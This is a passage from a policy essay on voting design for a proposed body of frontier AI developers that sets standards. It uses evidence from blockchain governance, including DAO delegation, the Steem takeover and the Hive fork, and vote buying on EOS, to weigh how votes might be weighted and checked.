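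ENS, an organisation that registers names for blockchain accounts, is the best example of widespread delegation. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that, on average, about 60 percent of ENS token holders either voted or had a delegate who voted for them. But widespread delegation can still concentrate votes. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) reconstructed delegations up to June 2025 and found that one ENS delegate held half of the delegated voting power.

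Delegates are often people who already had power. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) used blockchain data from September 2025 to examine 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the top ten holders had more than half of the voting power. They also compared the top ten's share of votes with and without delegated tokens. The difference was negligible in about 40 percent of the DAOs that allowed delegation, but more than five percentage points in a fifth of the sample. The largest increase was 19.5 points, at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software.

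Delegation did not bring most of the tokens into voting either. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require holders to register before voting, and on average 21 percent of the outstanding tokens in those DAOs were registered. Pahari and colleagues traced many of the unregistered tokens to exchanges and lending services, where the owners had deposited them to trade or earn a return. Some of these owners may have wanted to vote, so indifference may not explain all of the low turnout.

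Many delegates don't vote either. In the median DAO in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, the number of accounts that voted on a recent proposal was only 3.2 percent of the number of registered delegates, and their votes came to 4.3 percent of the token supply. The ten largest delegates held about 98 percent of the delegated voting power, so many of the inactive delegates had almost no votes to cast. Delegation was supposed to solve that same problem for small holders.

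Newer blockchains show a similar pattern. On Cardano, holders delegate to representatives who vote on how to run the chain. In March 2026, active delegations covered only 15.7 percent of the circulating supply, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), and the top ten representatives had 48.7 percent of the active voting power. Because participation was so low, they needed votes from less than 8 percent of circulating tokens to reach that share.

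On Solana, another large blockchain, holders delegate tokens to validators, the operators who check and produce its blocks. Sokoto et al. tracked delegations from December 2024 to March 2026. The number of delegators rose from 450,000 to about 600,000, much faster than the amount staked, so the average stake per delegator fell. But 10 to 17 delegators still controlled a third of the stake, enough to stop the chain from agreeing on new blocks if their validators acted together. Some of these delegators were intermediaries with many customers, so the figures measure who allocates the stake, not who owns it. Solana's delegators also aren't voting on rules, so this is weaker evidence about governance than the Cardano figures.

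The Solana study is more useful on how well people supervise their delegates. Validators keep part of the rewards as a commission. Sokoto et al. found 309 validators that had switched between charging 0 and 100 percent, and suggest that some were trying to exploit inattentive delegators. A delegator needs less information than a voter but still has to check on the delegate occasionally, and a small holder has little reason to do even that.

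However, holders seem to reward competence and effort when choosing delegates. Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, studied wallets that had been among the top five voters in at least one Uniswap vote between September 2020 and April 2022. Other holders delegated far more votes to the wallets that had submitted proposals, especially successful ones.

Affiliates of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an early investor in Uniswap, also received far more votes. These affiliated delegates voted against the firm only once in the eleven on-chain votes it took part in. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect that the firm kept tight control while appearing to spread power over several delegates. Agreement alone can't prove this, because the firm may have chosen delegates who already shared its views. But counting delegates would overstate the number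 of independent opinions.

Delegation has brought some absent holders into the vote, and quite a lot of them at ENS, but it has rarely spread control more widely. Its effect on concentration ranges from almost nothing to a large increase, depending mainly on whether small holders delegate and how many delegates they choose between.

### Would small AI developers vote?

The cost of voting looks very different for an AI company. Suppose a proposed testing standard would cost a small developer $2 million, and studying the proposal properly would take $20,000 of staff time. Voting is worthwhile if the developer has more than a 1 percent chance of changing the outcome. The developer would also need to study the standard to comply with it, so voting would add almost no cost. In a body with a dozen members, I would expect nearly all to vote on anything important.

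Size-weighted votes could still discourage small members. A developer whose votes can never change the outcome, like the bloc with 25 percent under a 71 percent quota, would have little reason to pay for a careful analysis or to negotiate over the text. It might vote anyway to put its objection on record, in which case turnout would be 100 percent even though the developer had no influence.

Delegation could also do more harm in a small body than on a blockchain. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (Gersbach, Schneider and Shahkar, 2024) models a choice between two options. Each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of preferring the better-supported option, and people who don't want to vote give their votes to a randomly chosen voter. In the model, delegation makes the better-supported option less likely to win if voters start with equal weights. If one voter starts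 with a majority, that option is at least as likely to win as without delegation.

If three developers have one vote each, and each has a 70 percent chance of supporting a good standard, at least two will support it and it will pass 78.4 percent of the time. If an absent member with two votes gives both to one of the three, that developer has three of the five votes and decides alone, so the chance falls to 70 percent. If the three instead start with one, two and four votes, the largest already decides alone. An absent member can then raise the chance from 70 to 78.4 percent by giving two votes to the smallest, because any two of the three can now outvote the other.

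The random choice of delegate makes sense for anonymous blockchain accounts, but AI developers would know each other, so a small firm could choose a delegate with similar interests. Still, a developer that collected a few proxies could gain a majority even if no member started with one.

### Who writes the draft?

Voting is only the last step in making a standard. People first have to propose the text, review comments and attend the meetings where members settle the details. This takes far more time than voting, and the work can be shared very unequally even when anyone may take part. Messias and Ide collected posts from 14 DAO discussion forums and found that in eight of them the median user had posted only once. On the ENS forum, one of the 2,606 users had written 1,773 of the 20,395 posts, almost 9 percent.

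DAO forums depend largely on volunteers, so standards committees are a better comparison for AI developers. The European Union's AI Act leaves many technical details to standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of the private European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is drafting them. Once the European Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Companies therefore gain a lot if a standard resembles what they already do.

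CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's participants. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and public documents and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, while most of the European companies had one.

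A large company with offices in several European countries can get more people into standards meetings by joining the national standards body in each country and sending experts through several delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Companies can also hire consultants, who don't have to declare publicly whom they represent.

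Having a draft ready may matter as much as numbers. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies can then submit their internal policies, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame." A large AI developer with a detailed safety framework would have the same advantage in a new standards body.

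The count of 143 is incomplete, and people who advertise their committee work online may not be typical. In its reply to the campaigners, the European Commission (2025) said there were more than 200 registered experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure of over 300. The Commission had no official breakdown of the participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It agreed with the campaigners that industry has the majority, but called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

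None of these counts separates small companies from large ones. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations developing AI, reports that start-ups and other small firms have "significantly less representation and voice" in the committees. The companies interviewed have an interest in saying so, and interviews can't measure the size of the gap. But the claim is plausible, since small firms have fewer specialists to spare and less money to buy, interpret and apply the standards.

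Small firms can also take part through an association, much as small token holders use a proxy. *DIGITAL SME signs a liaison agreement with CEN-CENELEC's JTC21* describes one such arrangement, in which members of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance can pass their concerns to the association to raise in the committee. This is cheaper than sending an expert, but it gives many different companies a single representative. The Alliance itself has asked for more experts from small firms in the drafting, in its *AI Standardisation Request*.

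The smallest member of a body for frontier developers would be much richer than a typical European start-up, so the gap should be narrower than on JTC 21, though it might still be substantial. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI plans four areas of work. If each took half of one specialist's time, a developer would need two full-time specialists to take part in all four. That would be 1% of a safety team of 200, but 20% of a team of ten.

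Giving every developer an equal vote wouldn't solve this problem, because most of the wording is chosen before the vote. A small developer could help reject a bad draft, but it would need people in the drafting group to get a better one.

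## How was Steem taken over, and could outvoted developers leave as its users did?

A small developer with little say over a draft standard and too few votes to block it can only leave. Many of Steem's users left in March 2020, after Justin Sun, the founder of TRON, used coins that exchanges held for their customers to replace all 20 elected witnesses in under an hour. Eighteen days after the takeover, his opponents copied the ledger and started a new chain without his stake. AI developers would find it much harder to leave this way, because they can't copy a data centre. In a voluntary standards body, being able to leave would mostly help the largest members.

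### The sale and the freeze

Steemit Inc., which launched Steem, owned about 20 percent of all the coins, which it had mined at the beginning. It had repeatedly said it would spend these coins on development and never vote with them, according to the elected witnesses' *Steem Consensus Witness Statement: Code Updated*, but nothing in the software enforced that promise.

On 14 February 2020 Steemit announced a partnership with TRON, and Steemit's chairman said he had sold the company to Sun, as The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported. Sun did not repeat the promise about voting.

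The witnesses acted before Sun could vote. At 10 pm UTC on 23 February, according to *Wolf Witness Statement* (2020), most of them adopted a software change that blocked 12 kinds of transaction from five Steemit accounts. It stopped the accounts from voting for witnesses or naming a proxy, and also from transferring, selling or unstaking their coins. Sun could do almost nothing with the coins he had bought, which were worth more than $10 million.

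The witnesses described the freeze as temporary but gave no end date. In the comments under their statement, one user argued that a ban on voting would have been enough, because unstaking took 13 weeks and the community would have had time to react if Sun had tried to move the coins to new accounts. A supporter of the freeze replied that even one week's worth of withdrawals would make a very large voting stake. Another user asked why anyone would invest in coins that the top 20 witnesses could take away, and someone replied by asking why anyone would invest if Sun could choose the witnesses by himself. Both fears came true within three months.

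### Forty-four minutes on 2 March

Li, Palanisamy and colleagues used the ledger to reconstruct the takeover. In the first 27 minutes, three accounts staked coins worth $7,469,573. These three and six other accounts then assigned their voting weight to a single proxy. Over the next eight minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had almost no support before. Approval voting gave each of them the proxy's full weight, so every sitting witness fell exactly 20 places. The 21st seat rotates among lower-ranked candidates, so nobody can win it in the election. In the last nine minutes, the new witnesses lifted the freeze and began receiving votes backed by Steemit's own coins too.

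The winning votes came from three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which together staked more than 42 million STEEM that day. Sun's 20 percent couldn't be used to vote until the election was over, but it made the result much harder to reverse. *The exchanges used by Justin Sun to attack Steem*, a user's call for a boycott, adds that Sun owned Poloniex and that the new witnesses ended up with over 100 million STEEM behind them. The post is partisan, but its total is plausible, since the exchanges' 42 million and the 65 million in Steemit's frozen accounts add up to 107 million.

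An exchange keeps its customers' coins in accounts that it controls, so the blockchain's software treats the exchange as the voter. Two of the exchanges admitted to this practice, called custodial voting. Changpeng Zhao, the head of Binance, said he had approved the change in advance, thinking it was a routine upgrade. Huobi said it had understood from TRON that Steem was at immediate risk of attack. Both denied being paid and withdrew their votes. Poloniex had not commented when The Block published *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule*.

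Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, called the episode a "de facto bribe attack". He meant that exchanges get people's votes in return for a convenient place to keep their coins, so the term doesn't imply that anyone paid Binance or Huobi. Zhao also said that Binance had no interest in governing blockchains. This is probably more important, because a custodian with no interest in the outcome has little reason to check what it is voting for. Customers bore the risk, because the exchanges had locked up coins for 13 weeks that customers might want to withdraw at any time. Steemit's team had to promise an emergency change that would shorten the wait to a few days.

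The exchanges had mostly not voted with their coins until then, so anyone studying Steem's past elections would have missed most of the votes that decided this one. Li and colleagues found that the staked share of Steem's supply rose from about 50 to 65 percent in March 2020, and suggest that the extra 15 percent of the supply was used for the takeover. That estimate is probably a little too high, because the exchanges' 42 million coins were only about 12 percent of Steem's supply of roughly 360 million. Some of the other new stake may have come from users defending the old witnesses.

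Sun said the witnesses, not he, had broken the rules. He called them "malicious hackers" who had frozen property that Steemit legally owned, and said lawyers had told him the freeze was criminal. He had a real grievance, and he could hardly have lifted the freeze without winning most of the committee, because lifting it required the approval of 17 witnesses. But his team also announced that it would keep control for another four to six weeks.

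### How much weight does a takeover need?

Li, Palanisamy and colleagues use the Steem case to build a general model of takeovers. If a committee has *n* elected seats and a proposal needs *t* approvals, an attacker has to win *t* seats, leaving *n* − *t* for everyone else. The attacker's candidates therefore have to match the votes of the existing candidate ranked *n* − *t* + 1. On Steem, with 20 elected seats and 17 approvals needed, that is the witness in fourth place.

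If the existing voters don't react, the voting weight that the attacker needs is what the study calls passive resistance:

*R<sub>P</sub>* = *t* × *p*<sub>*n*−*t*+1</sub> / *ζ*.

Here *p*<sub>*n*−*t*+1</sub> is the weight behind the candidate the attacker must match, and *ζ* is the number of the attacker's candidates that one coin can back at full weight. On Steem, *ζ* and *t* are both 17, so they cancel. If the fourth-placed witness has 40 million coins' worth of votes, an attacker with 40 million can win 17 seats (the model lets attackers win ties). Coins that owners have left unstaked and votes for candidates far down the list don't change this result.

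The model treats organised resistance to a takeover as a game in which the defenders vote first and the attacker responds after seeing their votes on the ledger. Steem, like EOSIO, gives each voter 30 votes, so an attacker only has to match the defenders' weight. If each voter had four votes, the attacker would need 4.25 times the defenders' weight (17/4), because the attacker must win 17 elected seats and the defenders only four. The study lists TRON's current ratio of attacker to defender weight as 1, but its own formula gives 2.11 because TRON uses cumulative voting.

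When the researchers applied the model to two years of real votes, they generally found EOSIO harder to take over than Steem. Voting power was more unequal on Steem, so fewer of its largest voters would have had to combine to take it over. In the month of the takeover, that number fell to one.

The model measures how much weight an attacker needs but not how hard that weight is to get. Sun apparently only had to tell two exchanges that the network needed help. The model also covers only one round, whereas Steem's users fought back for weeks. On the day of the takeover, a well-known user urged others to make him their proxy or to cast all 30 of their votes for the same displaced witnesses. Within a day, voters sent nearly 40,000 voting and delegating transactions, about a hundred times the usual daily number. Ten days later, every witness on the user's list was in the top 25.

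Li, Palanisamy and colleagues also propose defending against takeovers with a reserve of coins that always backs the top *n* − *t* + 1 candidates, which on Steem would be the top four. The reserve would follow the ranking produced by everyone else's votes, so it wouldn't choose the leaders. But it would make it harder to replace much of the committee at once, even if most voters wanted to.

### Block.one's failed transfer

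EOSIO's producers seem to have met less resistance when they blocked payments to Block.one in December 2021. Block.one was due 100 million tokens over ten years in return for supporting the network. *EOS Community Revolts and Blocks $250 Million Payments to Block.one* (Drage, 2021) reports that 67 million were still to come. According to ForkLog, almost half of these were meant for a new project of the entrepreneur Brock Pierce. Many producers thought Block.one had not earned the tokens. In the EOS Network Foundation's *ENF Statement on EOS Network Actions Taken on December 8th*, an organisation that leading producers belonged to complained that Block.one's work on the software had declined sharply and that senior developers had left.

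The producers gave more warning than Steem's witnesses, who announced their freeze only after installing it. ChainCatcher dates the producers' proposal to 30 November 2021. On 7 December more than 20 leading producers publicly declared their positions, and the next day, after Block.one missed a deadline to respond, they stopped the payments. Token holders who disagreed had about a week to vote the producers out.

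Li, Palanisamy and colleagues attribute the different outcome to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers. They may be right, but Block.one doesn't seem to have tried to replace the producers, so its defeat is weak evidence of that resistance. Sun also had a stronger reason to fight than Block.one did, and a more persuasive case to make to the exchanges, because Steem's witnesses froze coins he had already paid for. The EOS Network Foundation said that the EOS producers had frozen only tokens that Block.one was to earn in the future.

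### Leaving by copying the ledger

After Binance withdrew its votes, Steem's old witnesses began to win back seats, but a user commenting on the boycott post counted 11 of Sun's witnesses in the top 20. Changing the rules took 17 approvals, so neither side could do it alone. Sun's opponents could stop him from running the chain, but they couldn't freeze his coins again.

Steem's users left instead for a new chain, Hive. According to *Announcing the Launch of Hive Blockchain*, Hive would start as a copy of Steem at 14:00 UTC on 20 March 2020. *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain Online Social Networks* (Ba, Dileo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same time for the block at which the two ledgers separate. A user with 10 liquid coins and 1,000 staked coins on Steem now had the same balances on Hive too, along with the same password and old posts. Users could therefore move without selling anything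 or asking Sun's permission.

Hive's founders did not copy Steemit's coins or those of people who had "actively contributed to" the centralisation of Steem and publicly supported it. Several users asked for a list of the excluded accounts, and one said there was still no answer. The witnesses who ran Steem after the split said in *Steem Consensus Witness Statement: Hardfork 0.23* that Hive had withheld 83.2 million coins, about 23 percent of the supply, from 326 users. If Steemit's 65 million are part of this total, about 18 million belonged to other people. The new witnesses had good reason to make Hive look bad, but they also pointed to the block that recorded the transfers, so anybody could check the figures.

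Hive immediately changed one rule so that newly staked coins count in elections only after 30 days. Steem had counted staked coins at once and then locked them for 13 weeks. Under Hive's rule, the exchanges' votes would not have counted until the start of April, giving their customers a month to object.

Users who left also put their old coins at risk. On 20 May 2020, Steem's new witnesses seized 23.6 million STEEM, worth about $6.3 million, from 64 accounts (CoinDesk's *Steem Hard Fork Confiscates $6.3M, Community Immediately Takes It Back*, 2020). One owner put his loss at around $1 million. Sun denied any involvement. Someone then diverted the coins to the exchange Bittrex to be returned to their owners. But Bittrex's representative said the blockchain's consensus, "regardless of how it was reached", had assigned the coins to the account that had received them in the seizure (CoinDesk's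 *Caught Up in Steem Squabble, Bittrex to Return Tokens Diverted*).

Selling in time would have been difficult. Unstaking took 13 weeks, and the seizure came less than nine weeks after the split, so even a user who began unstaking on the day Hive launched would still have had some stake left for the witnesses to take. The lock was supposed to make voters think about the long term, but it also prevented the losing side from withdrawing all its property before the winners seized it.

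Not everyone left, and personal ties seem to have influenced who did. Ba and colleagues grouped users by their social contacts and by their payments to each other, then looked at who became active on Hive by January 2021. Groups on the edge of the network were more likely to leave, while tightly connected groups were more likely to stay, especially if payments connected them. The study counted people who used both chains as having left, so its results don't show who stopped using Steem.

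### Does easy selling restrain large holders?

Selling coins is a simpler way to leave than starting a new chain, and it might also protect the people who stay. If a large holder abuses its votes and others sell, the price falls and the large holder loses money too. But whoever buys the coins also gets their votes, so a market that makes it easy to leave also lets an attacker buy votes easily.

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study in the journal *Management Science*, models this trade-off for organisations run by token votes. A large holder, or "whale", owns a share *y* of the tokens, and many small users own the rest. The whale can push through a proposal that reduces the value of the platform by a fraction *θ* but gives the whale a private benefit *B*. The users all oppose the proposal, so the whale has to buy enough tokens to reach the required share of votes, *q*.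 Buying quickly is expensive, and the cost rises with the square of the amount bought. Without the costs of selling the tokens later, the whale goes ahead when

*B* > *θVy* + *k*(*q* − *y*)²,

where *V* is the value of the whole platform and *k* measures how costly trading is. The last term is zero if the whale already has the votes. The first term is the whale's loss on the tokens it had at the start. It loses nothing extra on those it buys for the vote, because the sellers foresee the damage and the price already reflects it.

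The table's example is a platform worth $100 million, a proposal that destroys 20 percent of its value and a vote that requires half of the tokens. *k* is $100 million in the third column and $50 million in the last.

| Whale's initial share | Loss on its own tokens ($m) | Cost of buying votes ($m) | Benefit needed ($m) | Benefit needed if trading costs halve ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 16 | 18 | 10 |
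| 30% | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 40% | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The most dangerous whale in the example has about 40 percent of the tokens, because it needs few extra votes and owns too little of the platform to care much about the damage. Easier trading makes a whale with 10 percent much more dangerous but makes no difference to one that already has half. So in the model, easy selling does more to help whales buy votes than to discipline them.

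Lock-in periods help in the model because a whale that has voted for a harmful proposal can't sell straight away. They also attract users, who make the platform more valuable and give the whale more to lose. Conversely, bad governance can drive users out, leaving the whale with less reason to avoid supporting harmful proposals.

The study tests these predictions on 570 organisations between July 2020 and September 2024. It measures growth by the value of deposited assets and concentration by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. This index is the sum of the squares of the voters' shares and runs from near 0 to 1. It averaged 0.32, and the top three voters cast about two-thirds of the votes. Growth was slower where votes were more concentrated, but only up to an index of about 0.67. Growth was also faster where tokens were harder to trade. Organisations that gave votes for staked tokens grew about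 6 to 7 percentage points faster per week than the others.

The study's main result is that a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration goes with weekly growth 3.9 percentage points lower. This figure appears to leave out the curve in the study's own equation, which gives a drop of about 1.2 points for the same increase from average concentration. The direction of causation is also uncertain. The index counts only votes cast, so a platform that users are abandoning can look more concentrated simply because few of them still vote. The study partly addresses this by using free distributions of tokens to predict concentration, with similar results.

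Steem had the kind of lock-in that the model supports, but it didn't stop the takeover, because a lock restrains voters only if they own the coins they lock up. In the model, the whale buys its extra votes and then has to keep them. Sun got his extra votes from exchanges that staked their customers' coins, so the customers had to wait for the coins to unlock.

### Could an outvoted developer leave?

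An AI developer couldn't sell its votes the way a token holder can. Its votes would depend on the chips it needs to train and run its models if they were weighted by compute, or on its customers if they were weighted by revenue. To give up half of its votes, a developer would have to sell roughly half of its AI business, and the standards would still apply to the rest.

Copying the standards body wouldn't work well either. Outvoted developers could found a rival body, hire similar staff and perhaps adopt most of the same rules. Hive was effective because its founders could leave Sun's coins out of the copy, which ended his power over everyone who moved. Suppose developer A has half of the members' compute, and B, C and D leave because A keeps blocking stricter testing. They can escape A's veto by giving it no votes in their new body, but A still has its data centres, so the new body's standards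 don't apply to half of the compute.

Whether an outvoted developer could resign would depend on the type of body. If a government made membership a condition of releasing a frontier model, the developer would have to accept the standard, stop releasing such models or move its business to another country. Small developers would probably find moving hardest, so they would need another protection, such as a right of appeal to the supervising agency.

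If membership were voluntary, any developer could resign, but a larger developer's resignation would matter more. Suppose A has 50 percent of the four developers' compute, B has 25, C has 15 and D has 10. If D leaves, the standards still cover 90 percent of that compute, but if A leaves, they cover only half. Now suppose each developer has one vote, and B, C and D approve a test that would cost A $50 million a year. A can threaten to resign, and if the others would rather have a weaker test for all four than a strict one for three, they will give way despite winning the vote three to one. D could make the same threat but would win much smaller concessions.

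This is nearly the reverse of Steem, where leaving protected the side that couldn't win the election. A large token holder also can't easily threaten to leave, because selling a big stake quickly lowers the price it receives. A large developer would face no such loss by resigning. Its threat would be weak only if membership were very valuable, for example if governments and large customers bought only from certified developers. Equal votes wouldn't remove this leverage, and size-weighted votes would give large developers formal power as well.

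The people whom a weak standard would hurt most might have no way to leave. Their closest counterparts on Steem are the exchange customers, whose coins were used to elect witnesses they hadn't chosen. Those customers could close their accounts once they found out, and some users said they had moved everything off the exchanges. But a hospital that criminals attack using an AI model may never have bought anything from the model's developer, and it has no membership or tokens to give up.

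For the same reason, users would restrain large voters less in AI than in the *Management Science* model. In that model, a harmful proposal hurts the users themselves, so a whale has to worry that they will leave and cost it money. An AI developer's customers might even prefer a weak standard if it gave them cheaper models or earlier releases. Pressure on behalf of everyone else would have to come from governments, courts or outside members of the body.

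### Mergers and chip purchases

Sun got Steemit's coins by buying the company that owned them, and a merger of AI developers would transfer compute-weighted votes in the same way. Suppose A, B, C and D have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the compute, and a standard needs more than half of the votes. No developer can pass one alone. If A buys C, it has 60 percent and can. If each company had one vote instead, the same merger would reduce A and C's combined votes from two out of four to one out of three.

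A could also buy more chips. If the members have 100 units of compute in total and A has 40 of them, A needs more than 20 new units for a majority, because each new unit also increases the total. If it bought existing units from other members, just over 10 would be enough. The exchanges' coins on Steem worked like new units, since they had not been part of the vote before. Compute owned by companies outside the standards body could be added in the same way. Custodial voting could also return if cloud companies were allowed to vote with computers that their customers rent.

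A surprise takeover seems unlikely, however. The exchanges staked their coins in 27 minutes, but a large data centre takes far longer to build, and competition authorities can delay a merger. The other members would see the change coming and could respond.

A slow takeover is easier to imagine than a sudden one. In the *Management Science* model, the cost of buying coins only for their votes is the main restraint on a whale with a small stake. If votes were weighted by compute, a developer that bought chips to train better models would get more votes at no extra cost. The high price of chips would do little to stop a fast-growing developer from reaching a majority, even one that never set out to control the standards.

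A promise not to use those votes would help only if it also bound any new owner. Steemit's management kept its promise for about four years, until it sold the company.

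## Could outsiders check the weights and detect vote trading?

The members of a standards body could respond to a slow takeover only if they could see each other's weights. On a DPoS chain, anyone can calculate every voter's exact weight, but outsiders can't easily tell who owns an account or what the owner received for a vote. AI developers' identities would be known, but outside estimates of their compute are too rough for allocating votes, and even audited revenue depends on accounting choices. None of these records would reveal a trade made through a private contract.

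### What a ledger records and what it hides

EOSIO's ledger records each account's balance, stake and votes, when they changed, and which other account created it. Liu and colleagues ran their own copy of the software and replayed all the transactions to find how many votes each candidate had at any time. They didn't need anyone's permission, and readers can repeat the work to check the results.

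But an account is only a name of up to 12 characters and doesn't identify its owner. The same problem exists on Bitcoin, where *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* found one mining pool collecting its rewards at 56 addresses. Steem's ledger showed which exchanges voted for Sun's witnesses but not whose coins they voted with.

Evidence about owners therefore often comes from outside the ledger. In November 2019, EOS New York, itself a block producer, claimed that one entity managed six registered producers. Its evidence was that the producers' web domains all had the same registered owner (Shome, 2019, *Six EOS Block Producers Could be Controlled by Single Entity*).

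### Accounts that vote alike

Liu and colleagues found their 88 groups of large voters by comparing ballots from the end of each month. They measured how similar two voters were with Jaccard's coefficient:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of candidates that the two voters backed. The study put voters in the same group if their similarity was at least 0.9. This is a strict test, because two full ballots of 30 names must share at least 29 candidates to pass. Sharing 29 gives a similarity of 29/31, or 0.94, while sharing 28 gives 28/32, or 0.875.

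The method grouped voters using only their month-end ballots, yet voters in the same group also changed their votes at very similar times. This timing suggests common control, as do the shared account creators in most groups.

The same test found 35 groups among the proxies, with 162 members in total. In 17 of these groups, one account had created the proxies. The account octgenerator had created 53 proxies that all voted only for the candidate oraclegogogo. A small holder looking for a proxy could have mistaken them for 53 independent choices.

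Similar ballots don't prove common ownership, because people may follow the same advice. When a well-known Steem user urged others to vote for all the displaced witnesses, anyone who copied his list would have looked like part of a group. The test is also easy to evade. An owner with two accounts could change two names out of 30 on one ballot, fall below the threshold and still give both accounts' full weight to 28 candidates.

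### Producers who vote for each other

Liu and colleagues also searched for producers who exchanged votes within seven days of each other. Some, mainly well-known producers in June 2018, voted for each other directly. In other pairs, one or both producers voted through a proxy. Exchanges in which both used proxies were the most common and peaked in October 2018. Most of that peak came from two producers who jointly organised a proxy that voted for both. Liu and colleagues consider this natural, so an exchange of votes isn't by itself evidence of payment.

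To find larger rings, the study examined the accounts connected to each candidate by votes. If a candidate is connected to 20 accounts, the group has 20 links when none of those accounts are linked to each other and 210 when all of them are. The study fitted a curve to the usual relationship between the number of connected accounts and the number of links, then selected the 60 candidates furthest above it. It gave more weight to links with frequent, long-lasting or heavy votes, and used a standard algorithm to divide the network around these candidates into groups, which produced 11 suspected "gangs".

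The study chose in advance to flag the top tenth of candidates, so it would have flagged about 60 even if none had traded votes. A better test of the method is whether it finds accounts that were already under suspicion. Of 26 accounts that a 2018 press report linked to mutual voting, 24 were in the study's groups, 14 of them in the same one. But the network contained 334 accounts, apparently more than half of all the candidates, which makes the match less impressive. The match also doesn't show whether anyone paid for the votes.

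### The Huobi spreadsheet

The suspicion began in September 2018, when a Twitter account published screenshots of a spreadsheet that supposedly came from the exchange Huobi. According to The Block's *Leak reveals collusion on EOS blockchain*, the spreadsheet showed Huobi voting for 20 other producers, 16 of which voted for Huobi in return, and suggested that Huobi received tokens for its support. Producers had a good reason to buy votes. *EOS community in meltdown over allegations of voting corruption* (Canellis, 2018) reported that Huobi's own seat, ranked third, earned 833 EOS a day, then worth about $4,700.

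Huobi denied the accusations, and CoinDesk's *Vote Buying Scandal Stokes Fears of EOS Governance Failure* says that nobody could verify the claims or where the data came from. Block.one's chief executive, Blumer (2018), referred in *Statement* to "unverified claims" and said that the company might vote with its own tokens to protect the process. Anyone could check on the ledger whether Huobi and another producer had voted for each other. The alleged payments were much harder to check, because a producer could send tokens to an anonymous account with no known link to Huobi.

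It was also unclear whether paying for votes broke any rule. EOS's interim constitution banned it, but users had never ratified the document and had no agreed way to do so. The idea of a constitution was later dropped, according to CoinDesk's *Everyone's Worst Fears About EOS Are Proving True*.

Some producers soon bought votes openly. In December 2018, one called Starteos offered to share part of its income with users (Golstein, *Democratic Values*, 2018). The practice was normal by February 2020, according to the headline of CoinDesk's *On EOS Blockchain, Vote Buying Is Business as Usual* (2020). EOS Support's *How does voting work on EOS* compares it to miners negotiating a cheaper price for electricity. These trades were easy to see because they were made openly, but nobody had the authority to punish them.

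### Open votes also help the buyer

A person who sells a vote in a secret ballot can take the money and still vote as they like. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) gives this as one reason markets for votes usually break down. On a public ledger, the buyer can check how the seller voted and pay only if they voted as agreed. The price can also be very low. The holder of 100 tokens in the earlier example expected to gain $0.00001 from voting, so a payment of one cent would be worth 1,000 times as much to them.

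Markets for votes can become large. *B-Privacy*, by Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, puts vote buying on Curve, a token exchange, at more than $250 million. On Arbitrum, a blockchain network, a single vote-buying service controls 8 to 14 percent of the votes on major proposals.

A secret ballot is a poor remedy when votes have different weights, because the result can reveal how each member voted. Suppose four developers have 41, 28, 19 and 12 percent of the votes, and the body publishes only the result, 60 to 40. Only 41 and 19 add up to 60, so everyone can work out how each developer voted. Every other possible result with these weights would also reveal each vote. If each developer had one vote instead, a two-to-two result could come about in six ways.

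Breckenridge and colleagues tested this on 3,844 real proposals from 31 DAOs. They treated the ballots as secret and tried to reconstruct them from the totals and the voters' weights. *B-Privacy* reports that they recovered every vote in 791 of the 878 proposals with 45 voters or fewer. They failed on the other 87 only because voters with identical weights had voted differently. A standards body with a dozen members would be well within this size range.

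The body could publish only whether a standard passed, or add a small random error to the published totals while keeping the outcome correct. Breckenridge and colleagues estimate that random errors would make bribery about 3.5 times as expensive on average. Twelve members can vote in 4,096 different combinations, so even if the body only rounded totals to the nearest percent, dozens of combinations would usually fit the published total. But rounding would protect small members better than large ones. If a standard gets about 30 percent of the votes, a member with 41 percent must have opposed it.

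Open votes seem better for AI developers. Token holders vote mostly on their own investments, but developers would vote on risks to outsiders, who have a reason to know whether a company that promises strict testing voted against it. Votes would also be hard to keep secret in a small group that negotiates the text together for months. The drawback of open votes is that a developer that trades for votes could confirm that it got them.

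### Which compute would count?

EOS tokens are interchangeable, but "compute" could mean at least three things. If votes depended on chips owned, OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost no votes, because they rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out chips, could also ask for votes.

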